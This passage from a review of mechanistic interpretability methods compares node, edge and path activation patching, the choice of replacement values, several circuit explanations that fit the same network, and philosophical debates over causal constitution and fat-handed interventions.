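Heimersheim and Nanda also separate exploring from confirming. To explore, they suggest patching one component at a time with prompts that differ in a single respect. To confirm a circuit, they vary everything it is supposed to respond to, corrupt all the components outside it at once, and check that the behaviour survives.

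Finer patches done later do not overturn a coarse result if the researcher claimed only that replacing a layer's output changes the answer. The bigger danger is that a coarse search misses something. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both a Name Mover head and a Negative Name Mover head. A patch on the whole attention block combines their opposite effects, so the total could be small even if each head's effect is large.

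### Several explanations that pass the same test

If one alignment passes the test, others may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively. They tried to match the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms to every possible group of neurons, and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

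They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in them. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one.

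Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or the location. Different locations seem the lesser problem, because a network may compute a value in one layer and carry it into the next, in which case both locations are correct. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are much harder to accept, at least for anyone who wants to know which one the network uses.

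The count of 85 circuits and their interpretations matters less here because those interpretations did not have to pass an interchange test. XOR is also an unusually easy test. Apart from some added noise, it has only four inputs, so each variable has only 16 combinations of receiving and donor input. Wrong hypotheses about the three-number network have far more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, but reasonably ask for evidence that the problem goes away. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

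One response is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts what interventions will do. This is consistent with interventionism and may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network. But it means giving up the claim to have found *the* algorithm.

### Restricting the map

The problem becomes much worse if researchers may also re-describe the network's hidden states with any reversible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. A flexible enough function can then recover the input from the hidden state and substitute a state that produces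 whatever output the algorithm requires, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the function performs.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested whether untrained language models with random weights carried out a simple algorithm for indirect object identification. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% when they used a non-linear function trained for the purpose. With linear functions, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

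The natural reply is to restrict the allowed functions, for example to rotations of a layer's vector. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations. They count even the unrestricted version as implementation in a minimal sense, since it gives researchers control over the output. But a good explanation should also let researchers predict what the network will do on untried inputs, and a translation that fits only the examples used to find it won't. Sutter and colleagues found this failure when they tested their non-linear functions on names absent from the training examples.

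Generalisation to new inputs seems a better reason for a restriction than linearity. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear functions sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task. Linear functions may also be too restrictive, because some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear function can separate. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

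A ban on non-linear functions would not rule out the 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found, because those mappings used the network's own neurons without re-describing them. Restricting patching to whole modules helps more. The XOR network's six hidden neurons form 63 possible groups but only two layers. A researcher who patches only layers, blocks and heads chooses from a short list that the architecture fixes in advance, so a rival explanation is less likely to fit by accident.

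The drawback is that the architecture's units may not be the ones the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a case in which researchers trained a network on the four-shape task instead of building one by hand. The researchers could not match the algorithm's two intermediate variables to separate groups of neurons, and found the variables only after rotating a hidden layer's vector. Patching that whole layer would have replaced both variables at once.

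## The case for patching connections and single operations

Patching a whole layer or head gives every later component the new value, so the measured effect combines everything that those components do with it. This is true even when the network uses that layer or head as a unit. An account of a mechanism is usually more specific. Wang and colleagues, for example, say that the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act on the queries of the Name Mover heads. A node patch on the S-Inhibition heads can't confirm this, because it also changes what the later MLP blocks, all the other later heads and the final logits receive.

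Heimersheim and Nanda give an imaginary example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If a researcher replaces the vector for "Peace" with that of a random word, the model no longer predicts "Prize". So the prediction depends on "Peace", but either the head or the neuron might be the part that uses it. To find out which, the researcher has to replace the vector in the head's input alone, and then in the neuron's input alone.

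### Three ways to draw the same network

Whether such a patch is possible depends on how one draws the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe three graphs of a transformer that all compute the same output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use an example small enough to write out in full. It has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and each adds its output to the residual stream:

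$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

- The residual graph follows the program as engineers usually write it, with a single running sum, so a researcher can patch only nodes. Replacing the output of $f_0$ changes it in both places where it occurs in the formula.
- The edge graph uses the fact that the stream is a sum. Each component takes the output of every earlier component as a separate input, so $f_1$ has two inputs and the final output has three. A researcher can now replace one of these inputs and leave the rest alone.
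- The tree gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input, and copies components wherever several paths share them.

For the tree, the formula becomes

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In an ordinary run the four copies are identical. To patch a path, the researcher gives its copy the donor input.

| Patch | Copies of the input that change |
|---|---|
| Node $f_0$ | $x_1$ and $x_3$ |
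| Edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ | $x_3$ |
| Edge from $f_1$ to the output | $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
| Path from the input through $f_1$ alone | $x_2$ |

Edge patches can do everything that node patches can, because patching a node is the same as patching all its outgoing edges with the same value (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*).

### How to patch an edge or a path

To patch the edge from component A to component B, a researcher does the following:

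1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save A's output, $a_{\text{donor}}$.
2. Run it on the receiving prompt and save A's output there, $a_{\text{receiving}}$.
3. Run the receiving prompt again. When the computation reaches B, subtract $a_{\text{receiving}}$ from B's input and add $a_{\text{donor}}$. All other components still get $a_{\text{receiving}}$.
4. Let B compute its new output, and let everything after B respond to it in the ordinary way.
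5. Compare the result with that of the unpatched run.

In step 3, components between A and B keep their old values, so A's change can't reach B through them. But B's change can still reach the output by many routes, and for this reason Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, object that an edge patch still mixes all the paths that share the edge. They isolate a single path by passing only the change along it. For a path from A through B and C to the output,

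$$\Delta_a = a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{receiving}}$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$
$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

Here $x_b$ and $x_c$ are the inputs to B and C in the unpatched run. The last change, $\Delta_c$, goes only into the final step that computes the logits.

Researchers use the name "path patching" for several of these procedures. Miller and colleagues explain that the version in Wang and colleagues' work is an edge patch, except that it treats the MLP blocks as part of the connection between two heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser version that lets the components between two heads change in response to the patch, so a high score doesn't establish that one head directly affects the other.

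### Effects that cancel

The case for edge patches is clearest when a component affects the output by two routes that cancel, as in Woodward's example of a direct cause with no total effect. Suppose that

$$\text{output} = 2A + B, \qquad B = -2A$$

and that $A$ is 1 in the receiving run and 2 in the donor run.

| Patch | A as the output reads it | A as B reads it | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
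| None | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Node A | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Edge from A to the output | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Edge from A to B | 1 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

A researcher who patches only nodes will find that raising A by 1 changes nothing, and may conclude that A is irrelevant. Patching the edges shows that A has an effect of +2 by one route and −2 by the other.

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The node patch gives A's total effect. The edge patch to the output gives A's direct effect, with B held at its old value. The edge patch to B gives the indirect effect, the change when only B responds to A. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend this to any set of paths, showing that patching the set gives what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

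The separate effects add up to the total here because the example is linear. If the output were $A \times B$, with $B = A$, raising A from 1 to 2 would raise the output from 1 to 4. Each edge patch alone would raise it only from 1 to 2, so the two edge effects sum to 2 while the total effect is 3. The remaining 1 appears only when both inputs change together. So a list of single-edge effects does not fully describe a non-linear network either.

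It is also debatable how much the zero in the first example leaves out, since A has an effect of 2 when B is held fixed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a component erases information from the residual stream. The path that carries the information and the path that erases it each matter individually, but the researchers think it reasonable to leave both out of an explanation because together the paths have no effect. Leaving them out is fine for predicting the model's output on the inputs tested, but it is less safe on other inputs, where the erasing may fail, or for someone who plans to alter the network.

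### Three inputs to every head

Because an attention head computes its query, key and value vectors separately, many edge graphs give each earlier component three edges to the head instead of one. A researcher can then change what an earlier component contributes to the head's queries without changing what it contributes to the keys and values. Without this split, no edge corresponds to the claim that the S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers' queries.

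Splitting each attention head's input into separate query, key and value inputs makes the graph much larger. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) counts 11,611 edges in GPT-2 small, using heads, MLP blocks, input and output as nodes. With the split, Li and Janson count 32,491.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the split to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head helps the model predict "athan". In this account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head's query carries the current token, "N", and its key carries the mark, so the head attends to the "athan" that followed the first "N". Its value carries "athan", which the head copies.

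This account implies that each of the three inputs depends on only a few paths. The researchers tested it on a two-layer model without MLP blocks by feeding unrelated text through all the other paths into its two induction heads. If the account were complete, the model's predictions would stay the same. On their scoring scale, 100% means no change in the model's loss (its prediction error) on any token, and 0% means a result as bad as feeding unrelated text through every path into the two heads.

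The textbook account of the two heads' inputs scored 64% for the values, 49% for the queries and 53% for the keys, but only 28% when all three were tested at once. Adding further paths raised the combined score to 73.5%. Some of these paths let the heads match several recent tokens instead of one. Others allowed for the fact that one of the heads also makes words more likely to recur simply because they have appeared before. A node patch would have shown that the two heads matter, but not that the textbook account was so incomplete.

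Another argument for edges is that one component may have several functions. To make GPT-2 small produce less toxic text, Li, Davies and Nadeau found 12 edges to cut by setting the values they carried to zero. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567, while the loss on ordinary text barely rose, from 4.264 to 4.280. This suggests that cutting a few edges can target a behavior precisely. But the researchers did not test removing whole components, so the experiment doesn't show that cutting edges works better.

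### Too many paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip the attention block or pass through one of its 12 heads, and then skip the MLP block or pass through it. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of paths by 26, so twelve layers give $26^{12}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$, even before one distinguishes tokens or splits the heads' inputs. Miller and colleagues left path patches out of their experiments because such patches are so often impractical.

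The problem is much worse for searching than for testing an existing hypothesis, which doesn't require a separate run for each path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the same donor input to every path that the hypothesis leaves out, so they can compute the shared parts once and reuse them.

Searches have to take shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes an algorithm called ACDC that works backwards from the output and patches one edge at a time. It drops any edge whose effect is below a threshold, and looks further upstream only from the edges it keeps. Brunello and colleagues similarly extend a partial path only if its effect is large enough. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, their method scored 2.24 on a benchmark of circuit performance, close to the 2.30 for edge patching and far above the 0.25 for a random choice. On Qwen-2.5, a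 model with more layers, it scored 0.35, against 1.21 for edge patching and 0.28 for a random choice. They suspect the search found too few edges.

These shortcuts can also bring back the problem that finer patches were supposed to solve. If two inputs to B cancel, B's output doesn't change, so the edge from B to the final output seems to have no effect. The search drops that edge and may never examine the two inputs.

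### Where to stop

A more basic objection is that the mathematics doesn't determine how fine the graph should be. *APP* (2025) notes that the nodes of a circuit may be heads, MLP blocks or single queries, keys and values. Researchers could even make every addition and multiplication a node, but Li and Janson point out that the graph would then have at least as many nodes as the model has parameters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also let researchers split a vector into its projection onto a subspace and the remainder, which doesn't change the model's output on any input.

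A direct effect is defined only relative to the variables in the graph, so regrouping them can change it. In the cancellation example, we could group one of the two A's with B to get a new variable, $B^* = A + B$. The output is then $A + B^*$, with $B^* = -A$. The output is unchanged and the total effect of A is still 0, but the direct effect of A is now +1 instead of +2.

The claim should determine the test. A researcher who claims only that a head matters can patch the head's output. If the claim is that one head affects another through its queries, the graph needs a separate query input, and the researcher should patch the edge into it. Dividing the query into individual multiplications would add nothing to the test. Miller and colleagues apply this rule to circuits, arguing that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test those edges. Wang and colleagues described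 their circuit in terms of edges but measured its faithfulness by replacing nodes. The two methods can give very different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping all the outgoing edges of the chosen nodes can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The claim also has to specify what the replacement values leave unchanged. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its edges carries only token positions. Replacing that edge's value with zeros breaks the program, but replacing it with the value from another input has no effect, because the positions are the same in both. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

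Patching an edge can show that a particular connection carries something the model uses, but more than one set of edges may pass the test, even when the test matches the claim. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a simple copying task in five language models and obtained 75 circuits. The edges differed from run to run, even when the prompts came from the same source, yet the different circuits performed the task about equally well. Méloux and colleagues found something similar for the variables in their XOR network.

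## The case for tying every causal claim to declared variables and interventions

Patching a head and patching one of its connections can have different effects, and several sets of edges can perform the same task equally well. Perhaps researchers should therefore stop looking for the one correct level at which to patch. On this view, "this head causes the answer" is incomplete, and becomes true or false only when researchers specify what they replaced, what they replaced it with, which prompts they used, and how they measured the change.

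The average effect of a patch is then a function of four choices:

$$\text{effect}(V, r, D, m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[m\big(M_{V \leftarrow r(x)}(x)\big) - m\big(M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $V$ the variable, $r(x)$ the value that replaces it on prompt $x$, $D$ the set of prompts, and $m$ a measure such as the logit difference. A node patch and an edge patch use different variables, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a component can have a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 2, and there is no need to choose one as its real effect.

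### The replacement value

The choice of $r$ can matter as much as the choice of $V$, though researchers often leave it implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with grammatical agreement. After "The key" a model should prefer "is", and after "The keys" it should prefer "are". Copying values from the second prompt into the first reveals only neurons whose effect depends on grammatical number. Setting neurons to zero, or to their average value, reveals any neuron whose information matters, which could include one that detects the word "dog". Removing that neuron could lower the score of "is" in a sentence about a dog, but this would be little evidence of how the model handles agreement in general.

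Miller and colleagues found a similar difference in a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all its activations with averages, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the patch added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one.

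Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a test of a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace nodes, edges or paths, which replacement value to use, which tokens to intervene at, whether to destroy or restore the behaviour, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

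### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not another

In a trained model, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or from the test. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by using tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. At each position, one of the programs computes the proportion of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

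The compiled model has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP block and the second layer's head. The edge that supplies only token positions runs straight from the input to that head. The model needs this edge under zero ablation, but not when patching replaces the edge's values with those from another input.

The ACDC paper had already tested its method, which removes edges one at a time, on this model along with two other search methods. One learns which parts it can switch off without changing the output much, and the other estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. The paper's answer key listed the edges that the model needs under zero ablation, so it included the edge that carries positions. But all three methods searched by copying values from other inputs, or by approximating this, so they could not detect that edge and seemed to fail.

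Miller and colleagues replaced the answer key with the edges the model needs when replacement values come from other inputs. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second compiled model that reverses a list. They had also adapted two of the methods to work on edges instead of nodes, so the perfect scores depended on matching the unit as well as the replacement value. The result is hard to dispute because the algorithm is known, but a similar mismatch in a trained model would be much harder to notice.

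Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement value partly defines the task. For indirect object identification, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all. If the question is only how the model predicts Mary rather than John, they recommend replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences. This distinction is slightly too simple, because zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model into states it never normally enters. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to predicting a name.

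Some recent work builds these choices into its definitions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task by its prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success, and evaluates each circuit together with a stated patching method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses values from a corrupted prompt throughout and limits its claims accordingly, explicitly not claiming that its circuits work when everything else is set to zero. With averages instead, its circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function scored 0.00 in two models but 0.92 in a third.

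### Undeclared assumptions

Even a full description of a patch doesn't settle what the result shows about the mechanism. Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should be more explicit about how they get from one to the other.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow the idea of identification from econometrics. Evidence identifies a causal quantity if, together with some assumptions, it leaves only one possible value. They think that interpretability researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it established a causal claim, and never state the assumptions that would connect the two. For activation patching they name three:

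- The parts under study account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- The measure captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

To see how common the problem is, one person examined ten papers that Lin and Liu had selected by hand, including Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some such assumptions. None included a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false. Five used a score in place of stated assumptions and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

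Two people then independently coded thirty papers. They again found no section dedicated to assumptions, and judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The stricter count included only two of the seven papers on activation patching, but all three on causal abstraction and all six on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into a few directions from a large set.

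The larger audit is weaker evidence than it looks. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. They also agreed on how much a paper disclosed in only 57% of cases. The audit of ten papers did search the main texts, but its sample was small and selective, and Lin and Liu don't offer it as an estimate for the whole field.

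They propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, authors should number the assumptions, test at least some of them or say what would count against them, and explain what follows if they fail. This seems reasonable, but not every causal claim needs all three assumptions. A researcher who reports only that replacing a head's output lowered the logit difference by 2 doesn't have to assume that the head accounts for every pathway, but one who calls the head *the* mechanism does.

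### Matching the claim to the evidence

The second paper, *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), sorts claims by strength using Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. Evidence for a claim at one level isn't enough to support a claim at the next. For a model that refuses harmful requests, an associational claim is that some activations predict refusal. An interventional claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is about a particular prompt on which the model complied, and says that it would have refused if the activations had been different.

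As interventional evidence, patching can show that replacing certain components changes the average output on the tested prompts. Researchers who then call those components "the mechanism" are also claiming that the model needs them and that no others would do. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the exact quantity a study measures, the interventions it considers, and the set of explanations its evidence cannot tell apart. The 159 perfect mappings in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network are one such set.

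In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the method behind it. For 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. This figure is quite uncertain, because a language model made the annotations with some human checking, and the same model flagged only 41.9% when it ran from a fixed prompt. The figure also depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. The annotation instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the paper's own checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational one. Joshi and colleagues present the study as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the claims, and do not suggest that the papers' findings are unreliable.

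They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for some claims about networks. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a patch. If the patch is fully specified, running it gives the counterfactual answer. It is much harder to show that no other mechanism would have worked, or that a direction in the activations represents honesty.

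### Choosing a unit for a purpose

A declared variable can still be uninformative. If researchers replace a whole layer's output at every token with the output from a donor prompt, the model answers exactly as it would have for that prompt. The effect is well defined, but researchers learn almost nothing from it about how the model works.

Mueller and colleagues propose four criteria for a good unit of analysis. It should be sparse, meaning that the explanation uses as little of the network as possible, general enough to cover many inputs, selective enough to leave other behaviour out, and faithful to the original model. These criteria often conflict. Coarse units tend to be more general, while finer ones tend to be sparser and more selective. Training extra parameters to find the fine units may make them less faithful.

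The best compromise depends on the purpose of the study:

| Purpose | Suggested starting point | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a model does something, without a prior hypothesis | Single directions, found with a method such as a sparse autoencoder | The directions may not be the ones the model uses, and someone has to work out what they mean |
| Test an existing hypothesis | Subspaces of several dimensions, found by training | Researchers must guess the mechanism first, and the training may learn the task itself |
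| Find where an ability is, for instance to edit it | Neurons, attention heads or whole layers | The place that patching identifies may not be the best one to edit |

People also need to understand an explanation, but they may not need to understand a component to edit it. So a team trying to explain a behaviour and a team trying to edit it could reasonably choose different units for the same model.

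### Does this make causal claims arbitrary?

If researchers can choose their own variables, replacement values and measures, they may seem able to get any answer they like. The philosopher Michael Strevens similarly objected that interventionism makes causation relative to one's perspective. For example, if X affects Z only through Y, a researcher who models only X and Z will call X a direct cause of Z, but one who also models Y will not.

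*Interventionism Defended* rejects the charge because adding Y gives a more detailed account of the same phenomenon and changes nothing in the world. Both researchers can also agree that X causes Z, since only whether it is a "direct" cause depends on which variables they included. Similarly, the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 affect the answer whether or not a researcher's graph includes the Name Movers that carry most of their influence.

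Researchers decide which question to ask by choosing $V$, $r$, $D$ and $m$, and the network then determines the answer. Anyone who runs the patch with the same choices should get the same number, even if they think $V$ was a poor choice. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart, but the difference exists even if no one tests for it.

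Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises the harder problem that interventionism can't properly rank high-level explanations against low-level ones without effective limits on which variables people may use. A claim about a layer and a claim about a single query may both be true, and the theory gives no way to tell which explains the answer better. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, accepts that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions, but argues that some choices are better than others and proposes criteria for making them. Mueller and colleagues' criteria similarly help researchers choose variables for networks. But those criteria depend on the researcher's purpose, so the objection still holds in part, because facts about the network alone don't determine one best explanation.

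Researchers could also try many combinations and report only the one with the largest effect. This would mislead readers even though every published number would be correct. Joshi and colleagues' checklist helps a little, because authors who fill it out state which alternatives they haven't ruled out and which choices they varied.

The defence works only if the declared intervention has a determinate effect, which Dong also requires of a well-defined intervention. A coarse instruction such as "change the name that the head passes on" may not have a determinate effect. Researchers can fix this by specifying the donor prompts, but their claim then covers only those prompts.

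## Whether replacing a module's output is one well-defined intervention

A researcher who overwrites a head's output with a vector from a donor run knows exactly which numbers were replaced, but the patch could still mislead in two ways. It might change the answer by a route that bypasses the head's output, or the researcher might describe it so loosely that the description covers patches with different effects. Philosophers call the first problem fat-handedness, though they also use that term for something much less worrying.

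### Side routes and unavoidable joint changes

Suppose a surgeon means to cut one nerve and also nicks its neighbour. If the patient's hand goes numb, either nerve could be responsible. A more careful surgeon could avoid this problem by cutting only the intended nerve. But no amount of care would let someone fold a leaf without changing anything in its cells, because folding a leaf consists of changing its parts.

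In a footnote to *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) say that fat-handedness causes trouble when an intervention changes two variables that could each have produced the effect independently. They say a whole and its part do not compete in this way, since changing the whole necessarily changes some part.

The footnote belongs to a long debate about which parts of an organism make up the mechanism behind its behaviour. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if an experimenter can change the behaviour by intervening on the part and change the part by intervening on the behaviour. If neither is possible, the part is irrelevant. For example, blood flow in the brain rises during mental tasks, but Craver excludes it from the mechanism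 because people can still perform the tasks when an experimenter prevents the rise.

Craver wanted both interventions to meet Woodward's conditions. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that an intervention on the whole behaviour never can. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The argument goes as follows:

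1. The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes, so whatever changes the folding also changes the cells.
2. A whole does not cause changes in its own parts, because a cause must be distinct from its effect.
3. The touch must therefore reach the cells by a path that doesn't go through the folding.
4. Woodward's conditions forbid such a path if the touch is to count as an intervention on the folding with respect to the cells.

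The same holds for anything else that makes the leaves fold. Taken literally, Craver's test then implies that no mechanism has any components.

Woodward responds by letting an intervention on a whole change whatever realises it. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that this makes the folding and the cells causes of each other, because permitted interventions on either one now change the other. They avoid this by requiring that some intervention change a cause strictly before its effect. The folding and the changes in the cells overlap in time, so neither causes the other.

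But now the test proves too little, because a touch that changes both the folding and the cells may simply be a common cause of two separate things. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore also check whether every known way of changing the folding changes the cells. If the two were separate effects of an ordinary common cause, someone should eventually find a way to change one alone. This evidence is inductive, so a later experiment could overturn the conclusion.

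*Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (Romero, 2015) also defines components by joint change, but in both directions. As Krickel (2018) explains in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Romero requires that every intervention on a component also change the whole, while Baumgartner and Gebharter require only that every intervention on the whole change some component. The weaker requirement seems better because different states of the parts can produce the same state of the whole, so changing a part sometimes leaves the whole unchanged.

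### The 2021 reply and its critics

Craver and his co-authors respond by no longer intervening on the whole at all. They treat a behaviour as a process with an input and an output, such as a tap on a roundworm's head and the worm's backing away. The components are whatever lies causally between the two. To show that a neuron is a component, an experimenter needs three results:

- If the experimenter taps the worm but silences the neuron, the worm's response changes or disappears.
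- If the experimenter stimulates the neuron directly, the worm backs away.
- If the experimenter taps the worm and it backs away, the neuron becomes active.

The activity in the three experiments must also match. Brushing the worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but it doesn't follow that brushing kills it.

This view is close to the usual one in interpretability. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes each component of a network as a mediator in a causal graph that runs from inputs to outputs. Copying a value from a donor run partly meets the matching condition, since the component took that value on some input, but setting the value to zero may not. Geiger and colleagues note that some papers use "activation patching" for such ablations and for arbitrary transformations, and propose keeping the term for values copied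 from another run.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the reply gives up the original theory's purpose, which was to describe a relation between parts and wholes that differs from causation, and leaves only a search for causes between an input and an output. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, had already argued that such accounts leave no distinctive explanation across levels. This is a serious loss for a philosopher who wanted a theory of constitution, but it matters much less to someone patching a network, who is usually looking for the causes between the prompt and the answer.

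They also object that the three experiments can confirm a component but never exclude one. Craver and colleagues accept this limit and give two examples. Removing one kidney may have no measurable effect because the other takes over, much as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, does not change when someone pedals, so an experiment that starts with the pedals can't detect it. They still count the bracket as a component. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity and road friction would then have to count too, unless one limits components to parts of the bicycle. Patching likewise can't detect anything that behaves identically in both runs.

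Baumgartner and Casini's own theory defines constitution in terms of the unavoidable joint change of a behaviour and its parts. Roughly, the constituents of a behaviour are a minimal set of its parts such that every cause of the behaviour also changes at least one of them, and this must remain true however many further causes are considered. If someone finds a cause that changes the behaviour without changing any of those parts, the set fails the test, although some of its members may still belong to another set that passes.

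### What a patch on a head's output changes

These philosophers write mostly about organisms and simple machines. Their definitions can be applied to patching by reasoning, but no experiment has directly tested the result.

When we patch the output of one head in GPT-2 small at the last token, the head still computes its attention pattern and averages the value vectors. The run then discards the computed output and resumes from the replacement, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains. The pattern and the value vectors are unchanged, but they no longer affect the head's output at that token.

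A head's output can change while its pattern and values do not. By Baumgartner and Casini's criterion, the pattern and values therefore fail as a set of constituents of the output. Adding the numbers in the output vector to the set would not help, because those numbers always change with the output, which makes the pattern and values redundant. They are better described as causes of the output. Craver and his co-authors could still call the pattern a component of the head's mechanism, because it lies between the head's input and its output. The two theories classify the pattern differently, but this gives no reason to describe the patch's effect differently, so researchers can interpret the result without settling the debate over constitution.

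The output vector can't change unless at least one of its 768 numbers does, so the vector and its numbers unavoidably change together. It would be odd to call this a side route. Woodward rejects the term "common cause" for such cases, because the two supposed effects can't be set independently. Baumgartner and Casini answer that their argument needs only two different paths, whatever one calls the cause. For a vector and its coordinates, Woodward's view seems more natural, because there is a single change with two descriptions.

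The patch also has no ordinary way to affect the answer except through the vector that the researcher set. It may influence the answer through dozens of later components, and it may change the scale at which they receive other heads' contributions. These effects all start from that vector, so they are part of its total effect. Measuring the effect on a single later head requires an edge patch, but that doesn't make the node patch fat-handed.

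The patch replaces the head's output without changing the computation inside the head. The head still attends to the same tokens as before, so it would be wrong to say the patch makes it attend to a different name.

### Consistency holds for the exact vector

The consistency assumption requires that it not matter how a variable came to have its value. For a head's output, this follows from the architecture. Let $z$ be the head's internal state, meaning its pattern and value vectors, and let $g$ be the function that turns this state into the output vector $h$. Let $c$ be everything else that later components read. The model's answer is then

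$$Y = F(h, c), \qquad h = g(z)$$

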